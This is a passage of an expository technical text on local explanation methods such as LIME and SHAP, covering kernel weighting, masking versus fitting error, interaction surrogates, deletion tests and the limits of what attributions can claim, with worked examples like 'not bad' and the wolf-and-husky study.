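Lopardo and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model with a single layer of *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each word contributes to the result. They replaced removed words with a placeholder for unknown words. A word's coefficient was approximately its own contribution minus what the placeholder would contribute in the same position, up to a constant factor. A word that the model treats like the placeholder therefore has a coefficient of about zero, and Lopardo and colleagues recommend choosing the placeholder carefully.

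They also found that a word can receive a lot of attention and still get a coefficient of zero, because the final layer discards what the word contributes. They consider this an advantage of LIME over explanations that show only attention, since the word doesn't affect the output. Their formula closely matched LIME's results for the one-layer model, but they caution that it may not carry over to deeper networks.

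For more complicated image models, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the fixed multipliers with the model's average sensitivity to each pixel as the picture fades from the original to the replacement. Multiplying each sensitivity by the pixel's change in brightness, then summing over the pixels in a superpixel, gives that superpixel's approximate coefficient. *Integrated gradients*, a method that requires access to the model's internals, uses the same calculation.

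They compared the five highest-scoring superpixels under LIME with the five highest under this approximation. The match score is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. A perfect match scores 1, and random choices would score about 0.05. A very simple network scored 0.99, a twelve-layer network 0.71 and Inception v3 0.35. So in a complex network, a LIME coefficient is only loosely related to average sensitivity times the change in brightness. The approximation fails completely for random forests because their outputs change in steps, which makes their sensitivity to tiny changes zero almost everywhere.

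### Detectors that need several regions at once

Suppose a model outputs 1 when $p$ particular regions are all on and 0 otherwise. Turning on one of these regions changes the output only when the other $p-1$ are on. With fair coin flips, this happens with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, so that is each region's coefficient.

Garreau and Mardaoui derive the surrogate's coefficients for detectors that check whether a set of pixels is bright enough, assuming a wide kernel and a black replacement. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If a boundary cuts the shape in two, each superpixel containing a part gets about 1/2, even if one part is tiny. A slight change in the segmentation can therefore halve a superpixel's coefficient while the model stays the same.

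Shapley values divide the credit differently. If the regions switch on in a random order, the output changes when the last of the $p$ regions appears. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/p$.

Mardaoui and Garreau analyse text models that check whether $p$ words are all present. With a wide kernel and a long document, their formulas imply a coefficient of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ for each of those words.

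| Units needed | LIME for images | LIME for text | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

LIME's coefficients for images add up to 0.75 when the model's output requires three regions and 0.31 when it requires five, while the Shapley values always add up to 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a comparison of such scoring rules, confirms that Banzhaf values need not add up to the output when every unit is on. Banzhaf values give equal scores to interchangeable units and zero to a unit that never affects the output.

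Adding the intercept to the surrogate's coefficients doesn't recover the model's output. For the five-region detector, the intercept is −0.125, so the surrogate predicts 0.19 for the intact photograph, where the model outputs 1. The surrogate therefore lacks local accuracy, a property that Lundberg and Lee require of SHAP.

These differences can also change the ranking. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to its output when region A is present and 0.9 when five other regions are all present. LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values are both correct averages for this model, but LIME gives A 0.10 and each of the others about 0.06, so A ranks first. The Shapley values are 0.10 for A and 0.18 for each of the others, which puts A last.

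Any masked-input function is a sum of such detectors, each multiplied by a number. The "not bad" formula, for example, contains a detector for "not", one for "bad" and one for the pair. Because the scores are linear, we can calculate a unit's score by dividing each detector's credit among the units and adding up that unit's shares. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses this method to calculate the correct answer in test problems. LIME for images and SHAP divide the credit for single units and pairs in the same way as each other, so their scores differ only when a model's output depends on three or more units together.

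### How local is a local explanation?

LIME's kernel is supposed to keep the explanation local. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues based its weights on the distance between the original input and the altered one. They suggested *cosine distance* (based on the angle between two lists of numbers) for text and straight-line distance for images.

The package measures something else. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, it uses the cosine distance between the presence vector and the all-ones vector, for images as well as text. If a share $t$ of the units is off, this distance is $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$, and the weight is

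$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on how many units are off. It doesn't matter which ones they are, how large they are, or how different the altered input looks.

In the earlier four-pixel image, one superpixel has brightness values of 0.9 and 0.7, and the other has 0.2 and 0.4. Blacking out the first superpixel moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.14, and blacking out the second moves it 0.45. The 2016 definition would give more weight to the image with the second superpixel blacked out, but the package gives both altered images the same weight because each has one of its two superpixels off.

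The default kernel is also wide:

| Share of units off | Weight at width 0.25 | Weight at width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.000004 |

An image with half of its regions removed still gets half the weight of the intact photograph. The image sampler almost always removes about half of the regions, so very few samples are intact enough to get much more weight than that. For the earlier photograph with 72 superpixels, about 95% of the samples have weights between 0.32 and 0.68. The kernel has about the same effect as raising each superpixel's chance of being on from 50% to 51%. A default LIME explanation of an image therefore describes how the model responds to photographs with about half of their content missing.

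*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) also objects that the samples are far from the original, and argues that weights alone can't make them local. But its analysis uses a much narrower kernel, because it combines the width of 0.25 with the straight-line distance between presence vectors. An image with 10 of its 20 regions missing then gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Nearly all the samples have almost no influence on LIME's regression, so the regression's penalty on large coefficients pulls the explanation towards zero. This doesn't happen with the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe. The same width can therefore make an explanation extremely local or hardly local at all, depending on the distance measure.

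Tan and colleagues suggest building locality into the sampling. One version of their method drops the weights and keeps each unit with a fixed probability $q$, which can be well above one half. A unit's coefficient is still the average output with the unit on minus the average with it off, but more of the other units are present when $q$ is above one half. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls this difference the *weighted Banzhaf value*.

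For the second classifier of "not bad", the coefficients are $-0.1 + 0.7q$ for "not" and $-0.4 + 0.7q$ for "bad":

| Chance of keeping each word | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Close to 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The coefficient for "bad" changes sign when $q$ is 4/7, or about 0.57, and each sign is correct for its own neighbourhood. Close to the full review, "not" is nearly always present, so deleting "bad" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4 and its coefficient is positive. Further away, "bad" often appears without "not" and lowers the output, so its coefficient is negative.

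Making the explanation more local also changes the scores for joint detectors. Each of five necessary regions gets a score of $q^4$, which is 0.06 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.66 when $q$ is 0.9. As $q$ approaches 1, each score approaches 1, because removing any one region from the intact photograph turns the detector off. The five scores then add up to nearly 5, although the model's output is 1.

At that extreme, the score is the drop in the output when one unit is removed from the original. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares LIME numerically with this leave-one-out score and with the ordinary Banzhaf value. At LIME's default widths, its scores can react about as strongly to changes in the model's outputs as Banzhaf values can.

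SHAP isn't local in this sense either. A Shapley value is what we get by averaging the weighted Banzhaf value over every $q$ from 0 to 1, so nearly empty inputs matter as much as nearly complete ones. In the regression version, the Shapley kernel gives all the vectors with $k$ units on a combined weight of

$$\frac{d-1}{k(d-k)}.$$

With 72 units, the vectors with only one unit on have a combined weight of 1, as do those with only one unit off. The vectors with 36 units on have a combined weight of only 0.055, although there are vastly more of them. SHAP therefore gives the most weight to inputs that LIME's image sampler would almost never draw, including pictures with only one region left.

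The sign can also change in real explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau explained one prediction of a text classifier with many different kernel widths and tracked the coefficient for the word "came". It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. At the default width of 0.25, "came" counts in favour of the prediction, but a user who chose a smaller width to get a more local explanation could have concluded the opposite.

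Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of eli5, an explanation library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them with the scores.

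The width makes no difference when one surrogate matches all the outputs, because every weighting then leads to that same surrogate. This is why Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear image models doesn't contain the width. In the "not bad" example, the width matters because the two words interact.

### How many rows fall in each cell of a table

For tables, the sampled rows can weight the regression as the kernel does. An explanation with two columns divides the rows into four groups, or *cells*, according to whether each value is in the same bin as the explained instance's value. Cells with more rows have more influence on the regression.

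Sokol and Flach worked out the coefficients for this case. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of rows with both units on, $n_{10}$ the number with only the first on, and $n_{01}$ the number with only the second on. If the surrogate has no intercept, its coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy

$$a_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,a_2 = \bar y_1, \qquad \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,a_1 + a_2 = \bar y_2.$$

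Here $\bar y_1$ is the model's average output for the rows with the first unit on, and $\bar y_2$ is the average for those with the second unit on. The coefficients therefore depend on two ratios of row counts as well as on the model's outputs.

Sokol and Flach compare two ways of dividing the same kind of table into bins. The first places the cut points according to how the data are distributed and ignores the model's predictions, while the second follows the boundary between the predicted classes. With the first set of bins, $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are 4, 4 and 8. With the second, after adding a few rows to two of the cells, they are 5, 5 and 10. Both sets of counts give the same ratios:

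$$\frac{4}{4+4} = \frac{5}{5+5} = \frac12, \qquad \frac{4}{4+8} = \frac{5}{5+10} = \frac13.$$

If the average outputs also agree, the two explanations are identical, although only the second set of bins follows the model. Someone who controls the sample could use this to manipulate an explanation. The manipulation is easiest when the model outputs only class labels, because the position of the added rows within a class's region then does not affect the averages.

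The formula can also give nonzero scores to columns that the model ignores. Suppose the model outputs 0.6 for every row, and the counts are 4, 4 and 8. Both averages are 0.6, and the two equations give $a_1 = 0.36$ and $a_2 = 0.48$. With four rows in each cell, both coefficients would be 0.40. The surrogate can fit the constant output only through the two columns, so it gives them nonzero coefficients that depend on the row counts, even though neither column affects the model.

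An intercept solves this problem by absorbing the 0.6 and leaving both coefficients at zero. It also lets the rows with both units off affect the coefficients, contrary to Sokol and Flach's claim that these rows can affect only the intercept. In the "not bad" example, raising the output for the empty text from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower both coefficients by 0.1.

Row counts still matter with an intercept if the columns interact. Suppose the four cells of a table have the same outputs as the four texts: 0.7 with both units on, 0.4 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second, and 0.5 with neither. The surrogate's coefficients then depend on how a sample of 100 rows is spread over the cells:

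| Rows (both, first only, second only, neither) | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The model is the same in both samples. In the second sample, the first unit is on in 80 of the 100 rows, so the regression is fitted mostly to cases where the second unit raises the output.

LIME's default sampler for tables fixes these proportions in advance, because each unit is on in about a quarter of the rows, regardless of the other columns. If we ignore the kernel, the coefficients for this table would be 0.075 and −0.225. If we sample real rows instead, the proportions depend on the dataset, so two banks that use the same credit model could get different explanations for the same applicant because their other customers differ.

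## Does a close fit show that the explanation is true of the model?

No, a close fit shows only that the surrogate reproduces the masked-input function $v$, which gives the model's outputs on altered copies of one input. Readers may not be able to answer their question about the model $f$ from those outputs.

An explanation can therefore have two kinds of error. The *fitting error*, which fidelity measures, is the difference between the surrogate and $v$. The *masking error* is the difference between $v$ and what the reader wants to know about $f$. Comparing the surrogate with $v$ can't reveal the masking error, however many presence vectors one tries.

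Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cow in a field a 0.9 probability of "cow", and someone wants to know how much it relies on the grass. The explainer paints the grass black, and the probability falls to 0.3. But on real photographs of the same cow on sand or tarmac, the classifier's average output is 0.8. If $q(z)$ is the answer that the reader wants, here 0.8, the surrogate's total error is

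$$q(z) - g(z) = \underbrace{q(z) - v(z)}_{\text{masking error}} + \underbrace{v(z) - g(z)}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

A surrogate that fits $v$ exactly predicts 0.3 for the cow without grass. Its fitting error is zero, but the masking error is 0.5, so it gives the grass a score of 0.6 when the real photographs suggest 0.1. A surrogate that predicts 0.5 fits $v$ worse but is closer to the truth. A better fit reliably makes the explanation more accurate only when the masking error is small.

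The masking error also depends on the question being asked. If someone wants to know how black patches affect the classifier's output, perhaps because a camera has a faulty sensor, $v$ is the right function and the masking error is zero.

### Removing the fitting error

A surrogate can fit $v$ perfectly if it is complex enough. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) uses a decision tree in which each branching point tests whether a particular unit is on. A full tree over $d$ units has $2^d$ leaves, one for each presence vector, and each leaf stores the model's output for its vector. With ten units, the tree amounts to a lookup table with 1,024 entries. On three image datasets, with black as the removal proxy, the full trees reproduced the models' outputs exactly.

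Smaller trees also fitted better than LIME, at two thirds of its complexity, but complexity here is measured by depth for the tree and by the number of coefficients for LIME. With 12 units, a tree of depth 8 counts as two thirds as complex as 12 coefficients, although it can have 256 leaves. In a pilot study, eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but they found the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy.

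For tables, even the full trees didn't reach a perfect score, because many different rows share each presence vector. *LIMETREE* scores each leaf against the outputs for the individual rows, and a leaf's single number can't match them all when they differ. A leaf that stores the average output for its vector still matches $v$, apart from sampling noise, because $v$ is also an average.

A formula can fit $v$ exactly too. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, start from a version of the *Fourier transform* that has one term for every possible group of units. Let $t_i$ be +1 if unit $i$ is on and −1 if it is off. For the second "not bad" classifier, which scored the four texts 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the formula is

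$$v = 0.425 + 0.125\,t_1 - 0.025\,t_2 + 0.175\,t_1 t_2.$$

Dropping a term lowers $R^2$ by the square of its coefficient, divided by the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant. Dropping the term for the pair lowers $R^2$ by 0.65, which leaves the linear surrogate with the $R^2$ of 0.35 found earlier. Dropping the term for "bad" lowers it by only 0.01, so a surrogate with one term for "not" and one for the pair has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

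SPEX relies on most of the terms being close to zero. A text with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ terms, so SPEX chooses its presence vectors using a technique from error-correcting codes that can locate the few large terms without checking them all. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative. On long texts, SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that don't include interactions.

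The earlier SPEX method needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 units, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). *ProxySPEX* reduces this about tenfold by first fitting a large set of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. This works because important interactions tend to be nested. If three words matter together, some of the pairs among them usually matter too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, about 200 terms were enough to match the fit of the full set of trees.

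Two hundred terms are still a lot to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that even researchers have difficulty interpreting complicated interactions between words.

Trees and interaction terms do not affect the masking error, because they change the surrogate but not the mapping $h_x$. For the dog photograph in Sokol and Flach's colour test, a full tree built with black patches and one built with mean colours would both have perfect fidelity, yet they would attribute completely different shares of the evidence for a dog to the one uncovered region.

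Kang et al. and Butler et al. call their $R^2$ "faithfulness", but it compares the surrogate only with the model's outputs on masked inputs, so it measures fidelity.

### Which inputs count towards the fit

The fitting error depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP can have a negative $R^2$ on random presence vectors, meaning it predicts the outputs worse than a constant would. In the "not bad" example, SHAP's errors of 0.35 on the single words give it an $R^2$ of −0.31 over the four texts. This happens because SHAP's weights are largest for nearly full and nearly empty inputs, while a random vector has about half of its units on.

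The same issue arises for surrogates that use a table's original columns instead of presence vectors. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replaced LIME's straight line with a curve made of several straight pieces and reduced the typical error by 64.8% on average. They measured the error on 50,000 artificial points around each instance, drawn the same way as the points they fitted their surrogate to. LIME's training points were more spread out, so the test favoured the new method.

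A surrogate can agree with the model on every nearby point and still leave out what the reader wants to know. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, describe an instance far from the model's *decision boundary*, the place where the predicted class changes. If a bank's model approves a wealthy applicant and everyone similar, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" fits perfectly but doesn't show what would lead to a refusal. Their method searches for pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary and close to it, then fits the surrogate to those.

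### The 2016 recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people could read directly. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words were important to the model. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. A simpler method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often didn't affect their predictions.

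This shows that LIME's sampling and regression can find the right words. But these models took in a bag of words, the same representation that the explanation used. Deleting a word set its entry to zero, the same value as for any word not in the review. The masked reviews were therefore ordinary inputs, with no gap between the interpretable representation and the model's input space. The test can't show how well LIME explains a model that takes pixels as input or depends on word order. It also checked only which words LIME selected, not whether their weights were correct.

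The same paper also tested a model with such a gap, a random forest that took in the average of a review's word embeddings. Nobody could read the important words from that model, so Ribeiro and colleagues instead marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. A simulated user then had to identify the untrustworthy predictions from the explanations, and did best with LIME. But the correct answers came from deleting words, which is also how LIME builds its inputs. If deletion misrepresented what the forest relied on, both the explanations and the correct answers would reflect that error.

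### Deletion tests

Many evaluations share this weakness. A *deletion test* removes the units that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. In Kang and colleagues' version, the surrogate chooses the $r$ units whose removal it expects to have the largest effect. If $z^*$ is the presence vector with those units off and $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector, the score is

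$$\frac{|v(\mathbf{1}) - v(z^*)|}{|v(\mathbf{1})|}.$$

The score depends on the model only through $v$, because the test replaces words with the same mask token as the explainer. A surrogate that matched $v$ exactly would give the best possible $z^*$, so no other explanation could score higher, however misleading the mask token was. In Jain and colleagues' example, ResNet-50 misclassified a flatworm as a crossword. A perfect surrogate could get the best score there by selecting the squares that look most like a crossword when blacked out, even if they contain none of the flatworm.

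The test is only partly circular, because a surrogate fitted to random vectors may predict badly when just a few units are off. Butler and colleagues found that the units chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by a linear surrogate. This is good evidence that interactions help predict $v$.

Comparing an explanation with human judgments avoids the circularity, but the judgments show what a person would need to answer a question, which may differ from what the model used. Kang and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions for which people have labelled the sentences needed to answer them. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did. In one text with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled ones. But if a language model guessed the answer from a single sentence, a true explanation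 would do badly on this test.

### Predicting outputs for new presence vectors

A stricter test of fit scores the surrogate on presence vectors that were not used to fit it. This matters most when there are few training vectors. With 100 units and 32 vectors, a linear surrogate with no penalty on its coefficients can usually match all 32 outputs exactly, whatever the model does, because it has more coefficients than data points. Kang and colleagues therefore scored each surrogate on 10,000 random test vectors.

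In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to language models that answer questions from supplied documents. Each unit is a *source*, such as a sentence in the documents, and $v$ is the probability that the model would write the same statement with some of the sources removed. They fit a linear surrogate with the lasso. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adopts the procedure, the surrogate predicts log-odds because these suit a linear model better than probabilities do.

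Researchers tested the surrogate on responses that the language model Llama-3-8B wrote for 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions, and measured how its error depended on the number of vectors used to fit it. A small number was enough because each statement usually depended on only a few sources. A surrogate that also predicts well on new combinations of sources has learned how the model responds to removing them and hasn't just memorized the examples.

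That result is more useful for text than for images. Deleting a sentence leaves readable text, and a user may well want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without that sentence. The masking error is small for that question.

A surrogate that closely fits the effects of deletions can still be a poor guide to other questions about the model. Suppose a sentence in a document says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model also knows the date from its training. Deleting the sentence barely changes the probability of the answer "1932", so the sentence scores close to zero. But if the sentence said 1935, the model might answer "1935". The surrogate can predict the effect of every deletion correctly without showing that the model follows the document. It also doesn't show what the model would write instead, because $v$ tracks only the original answer.

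### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Re Depaolini and Hasson found that networks with similar accuracy can have different explanations. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity. The researchers kept the internal features of six image networks fixed and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated the training ten times per network, varying the random starting values and the division of the pictures.

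| Network | Correlation with ratings | Correlation after removing image quality | Agreement of LIME explanations across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

LIME's explanations agreed far better across the ten versions of the same network than between different networks. For a second method, which blacks out one small square at a time, the average correlation between networks was close to zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

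The third column suggests that the networks relied on different cues, so each explanation may be true of its own network. People tended to rate sharp, well-made pictures as authentic, and the VGG networks predicted the ratings almost entirely from image quality. EfficientNetB3's predictions correlated with the ratings about as well but also reflected something specific to authenticity. Re Depaolini and Hasson are mainly interested in human psychology and conclude that such explanations are weak evidence about the cues people use.

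The last column also shows that a stable explanation can fit poorly. For ResNet152, the explanations correlated at 0.86 across versions, although LIME's surrogate reproduced only about 43% of the variation in the masked outputs. The versions also shared all their image features, so some agreement was unsurprising.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged all 60 versions into one predictor, which reached a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings. LIME's surrogate fitted this predictor fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7. Yet LIME's explanations correlated only 0.5 to 0.6 with those from blacking out squares directly, and the researchers concluded that LIME couldn't replace the slower method. Part of the mismatch is probably fitting error. But the methods also remove different things. LIME replaced about 30% of the regions at once with the picture's mean colour, while the other method blacked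 out a single square. Neither set of explanations can be used as the ground truth for judging the other.

Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Sarpong and Commey also summarize the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The result described earlier is narrower. It says that a score can't guarantee a better-than-random guess about the model's behaviour near an instance, under three conditions:

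- *The method is complete and linear.* SHAP is both. LIME's coefficients for images need not add up to the output minus the average output, so this theorem doesn't cover them.
- *The model could be almost anything.* If we know that a model is linear, SHAP with the marginal rule does reveal its slope. An income £5,000 below average with a score of −0.1 means that each extra £1,000 adds 0.02 to the output.
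- *The question is about how the output changes as an input varies around its current value.* SHAP's scores do correctly answer a different question, which is how far the output is from the average, because they add up to exactly that difference.

The theorem would hold even if SHAP summarized $v$ without any error. $v$ is the wrong function for a question about a slightly higher income, because it contains only the model's outputs at the applicant's actual income and its average outputs over other people's incomes.

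Despite the theorem, a developer can still answer the question by querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Where direct queries are impractical, the developer can test whether an explanation method answers a particular question for the kind of model in use.

### Checks that can detect masking error

To detect masking error, we need a fact about the model that doesn't come from $v$. We can get one by building a model with a known flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow in the background. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The evidence that it relied on snow therefore came from unmasked photographs.

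They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This is better evidence than a close fit, but it concerns one conspicuous flaw and doesn't test the size of the scores. Zhou and colleagues did measure how much credit went to the right area, using altered bird photographs, and their results were less favourable. A method that succeeds on a model with a planted flaw may also fail on a model whose flaws are unknown.

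Ordinary inputs from a new source can test an explanation of a model already in use. If the newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting", as LIME's explanations suggested, it should do badly on text without newsgroup headers. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the newsgroups to 57.3% on the web pages. A version trained without many of the suspect words scored lower on the newsgroups, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages.

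For a single prediction, one can change the scene itself instead of the presence vector. *LIMETREE* includes a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which a network labels "tennis ball" with 99% probability. When the explainer covers the region with the ball, the network gives "golden retriever" 97%. One could photograph the same dog without the ball and compare the network's output with its output for the covered image. The difference would estimate the masking error for that presence vector. The dog may move or the light may change between photographs, so one would want several.

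Changing the removal proxy is an easier check, because it requires neither new photographs nor a specially trained model. If the scores change a lot, as they did when Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours on ResNet-50, they depend on the proxy as well as on the missing content. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the proxy doesn't matter, because the proxies may share a fault. Black, grey and blue squares all have sharp edges that few real scenes contain, so it is better to compare different kinds of proxy, such as a flat colour and an inpainted background. Deletion tests can also use a different proxy from the explanation, so that a surrogate that fits its own $v$ perfectly is not guaranteed the best result.

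## What can such an explanation truthfully claim?

On its own, an explanation built on presence vectors supports only a claim about how much the model's output changed on average when a program removed particular units in a particular way. Readers usually also want to know what the model relied on, whether it recognized a familiar concept, or how it will respond to other inputs. The explanation can suggest answers, but confirming them requires other evidence.

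Consider the sentence "The model said wolf because of the snow." It could make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest with invented numbers:

| Claim | The sentence rewritten | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | "With grey paint over the missing regions, the probability of 'wolf' averaged 0.3 higher when the bottom-left region was visible." | A record of the procedure and enough samples |
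| Dependence | "In this photograph, the content of the bottom-left region raises the probability of 'wolf'." | Similar results with other plausible contents in that region |
| Concept | "The probability is higher because that region shows snow." | Tests that separate snow from the region's other properties |
| Behaviour | "The model tends to answer 'wolf' when an animal is standing in snow." | The model's answers on many real photographs |

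### Supporting the four claims

A masking claim is hard to get wrong because it only describes an experiment the program has carried out. It can be true even when the surrogate fits badly. The linear surrogate for the second "not bad" classifier was a poor fit, but its coefficients were still correct averages. The claim can be wrong if it is based on too few samples or describes the wrong average. For example, a SHAP score gives extra weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, so "averaged 0.3 higher" could misdescribe it.

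A dependence claim is about the region's original content, so it can be false even when the masking claim is true. For example, if grey patches happen to look like a husky's coat, covering any region with grey lowers the probability of "wolf", even if the region's original content made no difference.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that LIME does not specify what a unit's contribution is compared with. Comparing a picture with plain grey makes its grey pixels seem to have no effect, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the model seem to use only fine texture and ignore colour. A dependence claim should therefore name the alternative, such as "compared with grass or bare earth". A researcher can test the claim by pasting several such backgrounds into the region and checking whether the probability falls each time.

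A claim that the model uses a concept, such as snow, needs more evidence, because each unit is only a region of the image. A region of snow is also pale, smooth and near the bottom of the image, and a presence vector switches all of these properties on or off together. One could separate them by testing the model on images with pale sand in the same place, or with snow in deep shadow.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of Google's Inception network for a photograph, to which it gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they concluded that the fretboard was why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. That is plausible, but the highlighted area shows only where the evidence was. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates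 this limit with two heat maps of the same photograph, which look almost identical although one explains "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Those heat maps came from a different kind of method, but a user of LIME can run the same check by explaining a second class and seeing whether the highlighted regions change.

A behaviour claim requires ordinary inputs, because a model may treat altered copies differently from real data. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker trains a model to discriminate on real data but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP build. The explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour on those inputs, so its masking claim is true, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model is fair.

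The stronger claims can also be true when the masking experiment shows no effect, for instance because whatever replaces the masked region looks like snow. Confirming that a model uses snow therefore doesn't confirm that the explanation method works.

None of the four claims is about wolves. Sarpong and Commey list three statements from published applied papers that attribution scores don't support without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They are too strict about the first, because if only one input to a program is changed and the output changes, the change in input caused the change in output. But this is a fact about the program. A medical study that ranks predictors by their SHAP scores shows what its model uses,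 and researchers need separate evidence about what makes patients ill.

### The wolf and husky study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to associate wolves with snow, and this known flaw makes it a useful test of these distinctions. After the students in their study saw LIME's explanations, more of them named snow as a cue and fewer trusted the classifier.

The behaviour claim rests on the 60 unmasked photographs, for which the classifier's answer depended on whether there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Even if the classifier followed this rule on all 60 and the photographs were a random sample, it could still break the rule on up to about 5% of similar photographs.

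Even here, the concept claim "because of the snow" is slightly wrong because it is too narrow. A light background was enough, so a husky on a pale beach might also have been classified as a wolf. The study couldn't show whether the students noticed this, because the three graders accepted "snow, background, or equivalent" in their answers.

Sokol and Flach's objection concerns the masking experiment. If LIME filled the snow with its mean colour, the off-white patch would still look like snow, and LIME would probably fail to detect the snow's effect. The objection is stronger for this classifier because an off-white patch at the bottom of the picture counts as a light background under its rule.

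If so, it is odd that the explanations pointed to the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues may not have used mean colour. They define a 0 in their image representation as a greyed-out superpixel, and this definition covers both the altered copies and the pictures shown to users. Alternatively, the classifier may have responded partly to the texture of snow, which mean colour removes. It took its inputs from an early layer of Inception, where networks typically detect edges and textures.

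The objection doesn't affect the conclusion about the classifier, which doesn't depend on LIME. But the study is poor evidence that LIME would find snow in general, because the method exposed one conspicuous flaw in one classifier and might have missed that flaw with a common setting.

The students saw the same ten photographs before and after seeing the explanations, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations, so some of those who mentioned snow the second time may simply have had longer to think. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell how many students would have lost trust in one if an explanation had happened to highlight some background.

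### Can an inexact explanation give understanding?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and one could use it instead. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% of cases are wrong can't trust the explanation for any case.

This argument works against a surrogate meant to imitate the whole model, but not against a masking claim. A full decision tree can match $v$ exactly for one photograph, but it can't replace $f$ because it can't classify any other photograph.

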